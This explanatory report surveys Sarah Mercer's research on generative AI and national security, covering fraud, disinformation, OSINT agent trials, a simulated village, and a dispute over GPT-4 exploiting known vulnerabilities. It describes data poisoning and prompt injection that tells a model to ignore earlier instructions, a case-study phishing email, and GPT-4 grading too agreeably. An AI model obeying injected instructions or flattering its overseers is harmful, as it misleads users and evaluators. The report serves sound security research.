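# Sarah Mercer on the security risks of generative AI

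## Sarah Mercer and the 2023 report on generative AI's security risks

Dr Sarah Mercer is a researcher and engineer at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. Since 2023 she has co-written a series of assessments of how generative AI affects national security. She and her co-authors published several of them through the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the institute that aims to inform UK security policy.

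*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024) lists Mercer as Principal Researcher in the institute's Defence and National Security Grand Challenge research programme. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, October 2025) gives the same title and credits her with more than 20 years of professional experience in cyber security. *Dr Sarah Mercer*, an undated profile page from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, lists her as "Principal Research Engineer" instead. Both titles fit her work, which includes her own research and engineering support for CETaS.

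That research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact, and what happens when language models drive them. For instance, in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to 310 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and compared the answers with a 2004 study of humans. They found a coherent set of personality traits that partly matched the human one.

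Three terms recur throughout her work. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, including code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on an LLM. An AI agent plans and takes actions with tools such as web search, with little or no human direction at each step. In 2023 the best-known agents were experimental programs like AutoGPT, which wrote its own prompts as it worked through a task.

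### The 2023 report and its evidence

In December 2023, Mercer and four colleagues published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), which they believed was the most comprehensive public UK study of the technology's implications for national security. Mercer was the third of the five authors. Ardi Janjeva and Alexander Harris were fellow researchers at the Turing, Alexander Kasprzyk is a mathematician at the University of Nottingham, and Anna Gausen was a doctoral student at Imperial College London. The text doesn't show who wrote which part, except for one case study that Mercer also wrote up alone, so its judgements belong to all five.

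Between June and September 2023, the team held interviews and focus groups with 50 people ("more than 50" in the summary) from government, industry, universities and civil society. They chose participants for their expertise and found others by snowball sampling, in which one contact leads to the next. They also reviewed the literature, held a closed workshop in October on language models and terrorism, and did two technical case studies with AI agents, mostly relevant to intelligence work. They acknowledged that the team had no legal specialists.

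The interviews show what well-placed people thought in the summer of 2023, but they can't measure how often anyone was misusing the models. Snowball sampling also tends to gather people who already know each other. Because the interviewees are anonymous, readers can't judge the expertise behind a quotation. The footnotes do show how many interviewees made a claim, which is sometimes only one.

The main finding is that generative AI mostly amplifies existing threats, such as fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. It adds speed and scale, so these harms may reach a larger share of the population. The authors hoped this view would dampen talk of "unprecedented" threats and direct attention to where AI speeds up harm most. Amplifying an existing threat can still greatly increase the harm, since a scam that reaches ten times as many people can do ten times the damage.

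Mercer and her co-authors sorted malicious uses into digital, physical and political ones, a scheme they took from Miles Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report on the malicious use of AI.

### Digital threats: cyberattack, fraud and abuse images

The authors reasoned that generative AI could help unskilled people carry out cyberattacks. A novice can ask a model for help with an unfamiliar technique, try it, go back with the result and ask again, gradually working up to a capable attack. The authors had some doubt about this, because a model might not write working attack code directly and the attacker would then have to work to correct it. They left open whether AI would enable new kinds of attack that even the best hackers hadn't thought of, and called this the most significant longer-term concern. Mercer and Watson took up that question six months later.

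The models are also new targets for attackers. In data poisoning, an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data. The authors cite a May 2023 paper by Alexander Wan and colleagues, who needed as few as 100 such examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. In prompt injection, the attacker gives the model text that tells it to ignore its earlier instructions. One official worried that a slight change of wording could make a financial system pay large sums into another account.

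The authors found a clear consensus that AI had made fraudsters more capable. Fraudsters used to have to choose between quality and quantity, and most chose quantity and accepted a low success rate. A language model weakens this trade-off because it can write a fluent message tailored to one victim (spear phishing), and agents might soon automate such attempts in bulk. Interviewees disagreed about voice cloning. Some thought it was technically solved. Another asked who the voice had to convince, since a distressed relative on the telephone would probably believe it, while someone examining the recording forensically might not. The authors reported concerns that there was no reliable way to evaluate voice mimicry and that much of the evidence in the press was anecdotal.

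Synthetic child sexual abuse material also makes it harder to find children who are in danger. Investigators rightly put real victims first, but as synthetic images become harder to distinguish from real ones, officers may spend scarce time on a child who has not been physically abused and miss one who has. Techniques such as face-swapping, which alter a real photograph, make the distinction even less clear.

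The authors also noticed a gap in the law. It was unclear whether a model trained on abuse images was itself illegal, or what offence people committed if they exchanged the model file but no images. They looked for a precedent in New South Wales, which in 2015 made it a crime to possess digital designs for 3D-printed firearms.

### Physical threats: weapons and radicalisation

The worry about weapons is that a chatbot can gather information that is public but hard to find. The authors describe an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four pathogens and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders.

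Janjeva and colleagues nonetheless doubted that such help would take an unskilled attacker very far. Someone without training may not know what to ask and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Working with pathogens also demands specialised, hands-on skill. Writing a credible phishing email, by contrast, takes little beyond a command of language, which the model already has. Their footnotes support the point about laboratory skill with a single interview with an academic, so it is plausible expert opinion that hasn't been tested by experiment. They also said that laboratories that let a model operate physical equipment over the web would weaken this point.

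The report's discussion of radicalisation starts with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and received a nine-year sentence in October 2023. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, and its replies had encouraged him. A chatbot is always available and its replies stay patient, and several of the experts thought that such a one-to-one relationship could change how people become radicalised.

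The authors expected less than that in the near term. They argued that radicalisation usually begins with a trusted human contact and depends on empathy and humour, which the models of the day handled badly. They thought AI would be more immediately useful to extremists for glorification, meaning propaganda for an already willing audience. A workshop participant added that jihadists care who owns the message and wouldn't readily hand it to a machine, whereas the extreme right may care mainly that it spreads. The argument about the "human element" relies partly on a 2017 RUSI commentary, written years before anyone could hold a long conversation with a language model, and it fits poorly with the Chail case.

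### Political threats: disinformation and surveillance

Disinformation came up in the interviews more than any other risk. Propagandists usually push a small number of fixed stories, so they benefit from a machine that can produce masses of supporting material for those stories and adapt it to each audience. They have little use for hundreds of new stories. Different media also reinforce each other. For example, a fake video of a politician's speech looks more plausible when fake photographs, audio and press reports come with it.

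The authors worried about the timing of AI-generated fakes as much as their quality, since fact-checkers need time to rebut them. Videos with AI-generated voices of politicians spread online before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. That October, a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, circulated on the first day of the Labour Party conference.

Some interviewees were unimpressed by generative AI's usefulness for disinformation. One official said that a state doesn't need it to run a disinformation campaign, because the hard part is having the infrastructure to put material out and getting it into the right places. People who shut down such campaigns also tend to look for suspicious behaviour, such as links between accounts, which better prose doesn't hide.

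The authors cite experiments in which people could barely tell news articles by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, from real ones, and in which AI-written texts shifted readers' views on gun control and carbon taxes. These experiments gave participants the texts directly, so they don't address the objection about distribution. The authors accept much of that objection and conclude that existing ways of countering disinformation might need adjusting more than replacing.

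Their account of surveillance and authoritarian use is the most speculative part of the report. They argued that the Chinese Communist Party could use generative models to enforce a single version of history, because it has great influence over the firms that build them. They also argued that Chinese technology carries its standards and biases abroad, and suggested that open societies are easier targets for malicious uses of AI than closed ones. Much of this comes from two interviews, one with an official and one with someone in industry.

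### Why errors cost an attacker less

In 2023 the authors judged language models too error-prone for the highest-stakes security work, especially where a system would have to make a decision or explain one to an overseer. The same mistakes mattered less to attackers. An attacker whose model writes a clumsy phishing email or malware that doesn't run loses a few minutes and tries again, while a defender who acts on a comparable error may let an intruder in. People add to the risk by trusting the models too much. The authors cite research linking a system's fluent language with a belief in its competence, which makes users reluctant to challenge it.

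The argument holds for attacks that are easy to repeat and where the attacker quickly learns whether they worked, but not for every crime in the report. The authors themselves say that a would-be poisoner with no training can't judge whether the model's answer is true. In that case, an error stated confidently may well end the attempt.

### Improper AI adoption

The authors thought that much of the danger involved no attacker. They used the term "improper AI adoption" for the "inappropriate and misguided attainment and deployment of AI systems". Many interviewees, they reported, considered such incidental risks a greater threat than hostile states or lone actors. One interviewee with experience as a developer expected the most catastrophic long-run risks to come from accidents.

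The reasoning is partly historical. When only a few people had access to the most advanced technology, security agencies could concentrate on the ones who meant harm. Generative AI became available to almost everyone at once, so far more people could do damage by mistake. Organisations then adopted it before they had checked it, because they feared missing out.

This does harm in different ways in different settings. Operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power and transport, are cautious by habit, but a supplier's staff may use AI to help design a document and pass on an error that nobody can later trace. In public services, departments may buy systems without coordinating, and officials may gradually come to defer to the systems' recommendations. Software companies that replace programmers with AI-generated code may gradually lose track of what their products contain. The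 authors also found books for amateur mushroom foragers, probably written by ChatGPT, that misidentified which species were deadly.

Their gravest example was the prosecution of more than 700 British postmasters over 14 years for theft and false accounting, largely on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that did not involve AI. The case shows what happens when an institution trusts a computer over its own people, but it is an analogy for generative AI rather than direct evidence about it. The claim that accidents pose a greater risk than adversaries remained the opinion of the people the authors had asked.

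### The government's own assessment

Two months earlier, in October 2023, the UK government had published an official forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It used the same three domains as the CETaS report and reached the same central judgement, that up to 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the CETaS team had interviewed officials and both groups were consulting experts in the same year. However, the government also had intelligence assessments to draw on.

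The UK government judged digital risks the most likely and the most damaging to 2025, and expected political risks to become as significant over that period. It also used a fixed scale of probability. It called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on that scale means a 25 to 35% chance, and said unforeseen threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which means a chance of 95% or more. Janjeva and colleagues gave no such probabilities and few dates, so their judgements are harder to check against what happened.

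The CETaS report put more weight than officials did on the barriers to attacks with weapons. Officials agreed that attackers still needed equipment, components and practical know-how, but they added that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI could make them fall faster.

The government took a similar view of accidents, warning that inappropriate use by a large organisation could set off cascading failures. It also worried that disproportionate public anxiety might keep people from adopting the technology and deprive the country of its benefits.

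### What the authors proposed

The UK held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, while the report was in progress, and announced a new AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. The report's first recommendation was that the institute use sociotechnical evaluation, which tests a system together with the people who use it and the setting they use it in. Existing evaluations concentrated on the model alone. The authors adapted a three-layer framework that Laura Weidinger and colleagues had published in October 2023.

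They worked the method through for election disinformation:

- At the capability layer, testers ask what the model can produce. They might request a batch of memes on one theme, or have it rewrite a news article from a new point of view.
- The human interaction layer covers both the target and the operator. Survey experiments can test whether the output changes anyone's mind. Testers can also measure how much the output improves each time an operator steps in, because a campaign that needs constant human help is harder to scale up.
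- The systemic layer takes in the surroundings, such as public trust in the traditional media, how freely people can obtain the models, and how narrow the expected margin of votes is.

This answers the objection about distribution better than the rest of the report does, because it gives testers a reason to look at reach as well as content. The authors proposed it as a design and left others to test it.

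They also asked the institute to keep a central register of model cards and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limits. This proposal addresses improper adoption more directly than the others, because officials in any department could look up a product before deciding whether it suited their purpose.

Mercer and her co-authors wanted red lines, or outright prohibitions, for some uses of generative AI. Interviewees named settings that require "perfect trust", such as nuclear command and control, where even a small chance of error outweighs any gain in efficiency. Other interviewees distrusted red lines because a government may draw one it can't defend for long, and would do better with standards that evolve. The authors accepted this objection in general but kept red lines for the highest-risk contexts, including decisions within critical infrastructure.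 For AI agents, they asked for a human in the loop, a record of every action and decision, and a written account of the worst the system could do.

On elections, they urged the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, to work with Ofcom, the communications regulator, on rules for political parties' use of generative AI before the next general election. The rules would specify which uses a party had to document. Ofcom would also teach the public how easily anyone can fake a well-known politician. The rules would bind only parties, and whoever made the Starmer recording could have ignored them. Mercer and her co-authors also doubted that watermarks, the hidden labels that mark content as AI-made, would be a complete answer. Paraphrasing can remove them from text, and researchers at the University of Maryland had added them to pictures made by people.

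They preferred to extend existing laws before writing new ones specifically for AI. But they wanted the Home Office to settle the legal status of models trained on abuse images, and the police to build a database of such models with Interpol.

At the summit, leading developers had promised not to release models until government agencies had tested them. The authors welcomed this but asked who counted as "leading" and whether the promise covered updates to a model already on sale. The testing body later became the AI Security Institute, and by 2025 Martin and Mercer were citing its research agenda.

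Progress was slower on another of the report's goals, an international body of independent auditors to check AI systems for governments. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in a January CETaS paper, *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, that various factors were still limiting both the supply of such services and the demand for them.

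## Generative AI in open-source intelligence, 2023

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from publicly available material such as news, websites and social media. The 2023 report has a chapter on how generative AI might help intelligence analysts, and the first of its two case studies is a trial of an OSINT tool. Mercer's online list of her work includes no separate publication on the subject.

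### The analyst's work and the "cognitive co-pilot"

British military doctrine divides intelligence work into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a country is preparing to attack its neighbour. Direction means turning that concern into questions that evidence can answer, such as whether troops are moving towards the border. In collection, the analyst gathers news reports, social media posts and satellite pictures. In processing, the analyst sorts this material, checks the sources against each other and works out what they mean together. Dissemination means delivering the assessment to the minister, whose reaction often starts the next round.

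Janjeva and colleagues saw a role for LLMs at every stage. A model can summarise far more text than a person has time to read, answer questions about it and draft a report. It can also play devil's advocate when a whole team shares the same view. They called a model that works beside an analyst in this way a "cognitive co-pilot", a term they took from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank.

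The evidence for these benefits was thin in 2023. In one US military trial, an AI tool took ten minutes to complete a request for information that can take several staff hours or days. This shows that the tool was fast, but not whether its answer was right. In another test, Professor Kenneth Payne asked a model to play an intelligence analyst and explain why Vladimir Putin might invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended before the 2022 invasion, so Payne could compare its answers with events. Its answer described an invasion as risky, with possible early success followed by trouble from foreign opposition and insurgency. The authors placed this near the middle of expert opinion at the time. But the test was a single conversation, and the question already suggested an invasion.

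For finished reports, the authors relied on advice from the chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a CETaS researcher. In *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, first published in July 2023, Adam C and Carter (2024) recommended treating an LLM as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work is useful but needs checking by someone more experienced before it goes any further. They didn't expect agencies to trust LLMs with the final product for the foreseeable future.

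Janjeva and colleagues were more hopeful about AI agents, because an agent can check what the model produces against other sources. They imagined a team of agents, each specialising in a subject such as terrorism or cyber threats, watching public sources day and night and passing hypotheses to human analysts. The two case studies tried out parts of this idea.

### Case study 1: a dossier from public sources

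Mercer and her co-authors report that their research team evaluated llm_osint, a free program that builds a dossier on a named person and then answers questions about them. They don't say who ran the trial or which models were used.

The program's developer explains how it works. Shankar, in *LLM OSINT*, describes first giving a single agent the whole job, but it read as little as possible and answered too early. Shankar then split the work:

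1. A "web agent" searches Google for the person's name and reads the most obvious pages, with the instruction to learn as much as it can.
2. A "knowledge agent" takes the results and lists topics that need a closer look.
3. A new web agent researches each topic, and the program can repeat this for several rounds.
4. The knowledge agent receives everything collected, together with the user's question, and writes the answer.

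Web pages are long, and models cost more to run on longer text, so the program cuts each page into pieces and uses a model to summarise each piece and then to summarise the summaries. Shankar used GPT-4 for the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for the summaries. Each web agent's task cost about $1, and two rounds of ten agents cost around $21 in total.

In the team's trial, the agents adapted their questions to the person. They looked into politicians' earlier jobs and voting records, and celebrities' recent and forthcoming work. They also recovered from some errors. When a search for one man's pets returned his age, the agent noted the mismatch and searched again in different words.

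The clearest failure concerned dates. The program reported that an actor had between 2.6 million and 8.4 million Instagram followers, because it had found both figures. The lower one was several years old, and the authors thought any human analyst would have checked. Shankar also tried the program on Shankar's own name and got a résumé that mixed information from different periods. The method may be part of the cause, since later steps can't recover a date that an early summary leaves out.

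The team also asked for a phishing email to Alan Turing, the wartime codebreaker. The invented sender, a Cambridge professor, asks which methods Turing has tried against the Enigma cipher and suggests confirming the request with "Sir Charles Babbage" at the Royal Society, although Babbage died in 1871, four decades before Turing was born. Shankar's own test produced a better lure, an invitation to a university alumni event that Shankar admitted they might fall for.

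Janjeva and colleagues called the system "simple and effective" and noted it needed no coding skills. They thought it could help write a first draft of a dossier, or help an attacker write personalised messages. They gave no error rate and didn't compare the dossiers with an analyst's work, so the trial shows the method was feasible and cheap, but not how often it was wrong.

### Case study 2: a simulated village

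The second case study tested whether agents could generate synthetic data, invented records that resemble real behaviour. Agencies might want such data when real data is scarce or too sensitive to use, or to deceive an adversary with a convincing "pattern of life". Mercer built this system and describes it more fully in *Welcome to Willowbrook*.

Willowbrook is a simulated English village with 12 characters and 10 locations, modelled on an earlier Stanford University experiment. Mercer wrote a few sentences about each person and place. Noah, for example, owns the café, bakes, and lives with his wife and son. The program repeatedly gave one of OpenAI's models (davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4) a character's description and memories and asked what the character would do next. The memories recorded the character's own actions, what others did nearby, and summaries of conversations. The program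 kept no separate record of where the characters were, so a mistake in one character's memory could affect everything that followed.

The characters kept sensible hours, served customers and introduced themselves to strangers. Mercer had GPT-4 read the saved state of the simulation and rate it on seven points, including how well schedules fitted the characters and how natural the conversations sounded. GPT-4's ratings were too high until Mercer instructed it to put accuracy ahead of being agreeable. Its scores still varied slightly between runs, but it found about the same number of problems each time. Mercer reports no comparison with real people's routines, so the experiment can't show that the data would fool an analyst or train another system well.

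The failures were often comic. Characters were relentlessly cheerful, visited places that were closed, and made breakfast again five minutes after eating it. One worked in the library while having lunch at the café. GPT-3.5 Turbo had another cook a family meal at the café instead of at home. GPT-4 made that kind of mistake less often.

The most instructive failure was "prompt drift", in which a small ambiguity grows as the system builds on it. After Maya and Pedro talked about pancakes, one character's memory suggested that they had agreed on breakfast and the other's that they had eaten it. Mercer reduced the problem by having the model write one neutral summary of each conversation and then rephrase it for each character. Condensing the memories every hour also smoothed over some errors and kept busy characters' memories within the model's text limit, which they otherwise exceeded by about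 lunchtime in the simulation.

Janjeva and colleagues concluded that such systems were better suited to assisting people than to directing anything. They noted that early results in LLM projects tend to look good, but reliable performance is then hard to achieve.

Mercer later rebuilt the village with GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to test how far newer models would help, and described the results in *Return to Willowbrook*, published on her website, drsezzer, in October 2025. She also changed the program to make time jump from one scheduled event to the next, which fixed the endless breakfasts. Other errors remained. A passing joke about "haunted potatoes" grew into a technical discussion of debugging "haunted carrots", and a Colombian character in the Cotswolds worried that noisy frogs had kept a friend awake. Because Mercer changed the models and the program together, the rebuild can't show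 how much each contributed to the improvement.

### Over-trust

The case studies support the report's conclusion that the tools were too unreliable for high-stakes work. They also show why it is dangerous to trust the tools too much. The follower count appeared in a fluent, confident sentence, and only someone who asked about its date would have noticed the problem.

The paper called for mandatory training on the limits of LLMs and explicit accuracy warnings in analysts' software. Analysts can trust a machine too much, but earlier CETaS studies had also described the danger that they trust it too little and ignore useful results. A permanent warning doesn't obviously solve either problem, because people tend to stop noticing a message they see every day. Some interviewees worried less about analysts, who already worked under strict rules, than about senior officials looking for savings.

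### Deleting information from a trained model

British agencies collect some digital intelligence under warrants that expire, after which they must delete it. They can find and erase a record in a database, but an LLM trained on the same material has no single record to remove, because training spreads each document's influence across a vast number of numerical parameters. Ready-made models pose a related problem because developers train them on text scraped from the internet, which one industry interviewee thought could be "a disaster from a compliance point of view" for an agency.

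The authors recommended research on "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model. An agency would need this if it fine-tuned, or further trained, a model on intercepted messages that it later had to delete. If the model only reads the messages from a database while answering a question, the agency can delete them there. It would also have to delete them from its logs of prompts and outputs, which the authors wanted agencies to keep so that they could investigate failures.

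### What the report required of AI agents

The authors doubted that agents understood context or had any sense of risk, and thought information-handling rules alone wouldn't give them one. They cited the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes software security guidance and warns against giving LLM systems excessive functions, permissions or autonomy. They wanted any agent that acts on its own to follow guidance such as OWASP's, in addition to having a human in the loop, a record of its actions and decisions, and a written description of the worst case. In their view, the agent's design must not obscure any explanation the underlying LLM can offer, and warnings about LLM output must appear at every stage of commissioning, development and deployment.

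They asked the national security community to follow these rules and to encourage industry and open-source developers to do the same. Keeping a human in the loop is hard to reconcile with their own vision of a team of virtual analysts working around the clock. A person can't approve every step of these analysts' work, so an agency would have to decide which steps need approval, and the report gives little guidance on that.

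### Open-source and commercial models

The paper mostly used "open-source" for models like Meta's LLaMA, whose trained parameters people could download and run. "Open-weight" is more exact, since developers usually don't release the training data. Within about a month of LLaMA's leak in March 2023, volunteers had added the conversational training it lacked and made it possible for one person with a good laptop to adapt it. Users could also remove a model's safeguards, which worried several interviewees.

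The same openness is useful to intelligence agencies, however. Officials said that open models suited sensitive settings better because they were less traceable than commercial ones, and that agencies could adapt them to unusual problems. One academic called the choice between open and closed models a "false dichotomy", since a developer can give researchers deeper access without publishing the parameters.

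Later research supports the point about sensitive settings. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found the same disagreement among them. Every query to a commercial cloud model passes through another company's computers, which alone can reveal what an agency is investigating. They concluded that the choice of model should depend on how sensitive the data is and what the law allows.

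### How reliable the models were by 2026

An analyst who receives a machine-written report needs to know whether its sources support what it says. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. After people had reviewed a sample of its judgements, another model compared each claim with the page it cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

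An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The researchers also treated a link at the end of a passage as a citation for all the unlinked sentences before it, which may have lowered the scores. The result still makes the report's warning about over-trust more pressing, because a working link to a relevant page looks like proof that someone has checked the claim.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This matters for OSINT because a thorough dossier takes many searches.

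Scores vary widely between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 68% for factual accuracy. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current error rates may well be lower.

Something similar to prompt drift occurs in these research systems, where several agents pass material to one another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone. In one system, AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations (invented content), and the rest were citation mistakes. Two simple changes raised the share of properly cited claims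 by 5%.

Evidence from intelligence work itself is scarcer. Palmieri and colleagues found more than 20 studies that named hallucination as a concern but only one that measured its rate in a complete OSINT system. That study reported 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Researchers had focused much more on collection and analysis than on verification and reporting. They had also tested agents only in harmless conditions, although an adversary can plant false material for an agent to find.

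Exam-style tests can overstate what the models can do. Palmieri and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with an average of 72% for 30 human experts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) instead follows an analyst's work from sorting incoming reports through deeper searches to drafting. None of the models tested on it described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. The review therefore recommends a division of work close to the co-pilot of 2023, in which LLMs help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and advice on decisions.

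Some of the report's other cautions are now out of date. It quoted the investigative group Bellingcat, which in 2023 thought chatbots might help work out where a photograph was taken, but only in very simple cases. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins as finding that the models had "improved dramatically" since then, though people still had to check the results. Bellingcat ran 500 such tests in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. An OpenAI model clearly did best, but Google Lens, an established image-search tool, beat most of the other models.

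Intelligence agencies have meanwhile grown less willing to wait to adopt AI. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the US National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" what takes analysts days or weeks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, went further that summer, saying that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because there isn't one (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

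## When malicious uses become real risks, 2024 to early 2025

The 2023 report left open whether generative AI would produce kinds of attack that even the best hackers hadn't thought of. In June 2024 Mercer returned to the question with Tim Watson, who directs the Cyber Institute at Loughborough University and is a science director at the Turing. They asked whether a model could, on its own, create new malicious software (malware) that exploits unknown flaws and evades the best defences. The answer in Mercer's draft is "Likely not – at least, not yet."

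### Why a model couldn't write new malware alone

Their first piece of evidence was that security companies had seen no noticeable rise in new malware since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. This is weak evidence, partly because 75% of the intrusions that the security firm CrowdStrike detected in 2023 involved no malware, as Mercer and Watson themselves note. Criminals did better by tricking people out of their passwords or buying access from someone else, so AI could have made malware easier to write without many attackers wanting it. A count of new malware also can't show how much of it a model helped to write.

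Mercer and Watson's argument about how malware works is stronger. A malicious program has to get into a system, gain privileges, stay hidden, do its damage, receive commands and resist analysis. The models had probably been trained on public examples of code for each task and could write something similar. But the tasks conflict. For instance, a program that copies files quickly steals more but is easier to notice. Mercer and Watson thought that balancing stealth, security and function required foresight that the models lacked.

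They also argued that the models had learned from mediocre examples. The best attack code rarely appears in training data because it is secret and valuable. A single exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can sell for up to $7 million. Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which their makers had trained further on malicious material, had the same gap in their training data.

The models were still useful to attackers. Microsoft had described five known hacking groups that used LLMs to write and repair scripts. A novice could learn from a model and an expert could use it as an assistant, but the result depended on what the person already knew. In October 2023, the UK government had similarly forecast that criminals would be less likely to succeed in creating novel malware with AI by 2025.

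### The GPT-4 exploit dispute

One study from April 2024 seemed to contradict all this. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws that were already public but that some users wouldn't yet have patched. Their agent, written in 91 lines of code, gave GPT-4 a web browser, a command line and web search. Given the official description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Nine other models in the same set-up exploited none.

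Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. It identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but could rarely exploit it. So even the study's results support Mercer and Watson's view that the models of 2024 couldn't reliably find and exploit new flaws.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the 87% figure. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, mostly a few lines long and linked from the US government's vulnerability database. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) argued that an agent with web search had probably found and adapted these exploits. Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of their 15 flaws, a different set of 11, became public after GPT-4's training data ended. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 remembered the exploits, but the agent could still have looked them up.

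In a single informal test, Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a vulnerability description but no web access. It failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts, code and outputs, so outsiders couldn't check what the agent had done.

Mercer and Watson sided with Rohlf, writing that the agents "most likely searched for the exploit online". *Generative AI in Cyber Security* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), the draft that Mercer posted online, says only that Rohlf's finding throws doubt on the claim. The draft's wording fits the evidence better. The nine models that failed had the same tools as GPT-4, so GPT-4 was at least much better at using what it found.

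Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert. Whether the agent copied the exploit or invented it matters little to the owner of an unpatched computer, but it matters more for forecasting. Defenders have until someone publishes an exploit if agents can only copy, and much less time if agents can write their own.

### Forecasts and the case for defence

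Mercer and Watson expected AI's role to grow a great deal over the longer term, though they gave no dates or probabilities. They described malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection or adapts to what it finds in a victim's network. They also imagined malware that plans without outside instructions, which would make disconnecting a network from the internet a less reliable protection.

They were more immediately concerned about unskilled attackers who aim known exploits at huge numbers of people and need only a few to work. If AI could write and test the code and compose the messages that lure victims, these attacks would be much more profitable. They told defenders to expect more attacks and to expect flaws to be exploited sooner after disclosure.

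The published paper is more cautious than the draft about truly new attacks. A section of the draft describes AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with a move no human would have considered, and suggests that AI might invent attacks in the same way. The published version drops AlphaGo and says instead that a model might produce something new and damaging by accident, perhaps through an error, because it can generate so much code.

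They also worried about legitimate programming. They cited a projection that the share of code that programmers revise or undo within two weeks would be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021, before AI assistants were common. Careless use of these assistants could put more flaws into ordinary software for attackers to find, and could leave new programmers less able to catch those flaws.

Their best evidence for defensive uses came from fuzzing, in which testers feed a program random or unexpected data until something breaks. Random data often fails at the first check. A language model can generate data that roughly resembles valid input, so its tests can reach further into the program. A tool called TitanFuzz covered 30% more code in one machine-learning library and 51% more in another than the best existing fuzzers. A researcher gave Claude 3 the source code of a small library for reading GIF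 images and asked it to write a generator of test images. The images exercised 92% of the library's lines and revealed four memory-safety bugs and one case in which the program froze.

Fuzzing suits an unreliable model because a useless test does almost no harm. The 2023 report made much the same point about attackers, who can try again. Models did less well at penetration testing, in which a tester, with the owner's permission, looks for a way into a whole network. PentestGPT solved most of the easy targets and some of medium difficulty, but did poorly on the hard ones. Mercer and Watson thought defenders would get more from the technology if AI and security researchers worked together, and Rohlf also ended by complaining about the gap between the two fields.

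### Inflection points

The malware paper was mostly about what models could do. The next month, in *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) argued that the risk also depends on whether malicious actors are ready to adopt the technology and on what is happening in the society around them. They drew on the literature and on people working in government to forecast "inflection points", when the risk from a malicious use of AI rises sharply instead of gradually.

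The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, later summarised the signs to watch for in *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*:

- For malicious code, they are systems that write sophisticated malware autonomously, cooperate in malicious teams or use advanced programming tools.
- For radicalisation, they are greater social awareness and persuasiveness, and a better ability to look up material and tailor a message with it.
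- For weapon instruction and attack planning, they are the ability to adapt to a particular context, connections to specialised AI tools, and automated targeting.

CREST lists wider conditions, including demographic change, people's over-reliance on AI, and decentralised training that could take development beyond central oversight.

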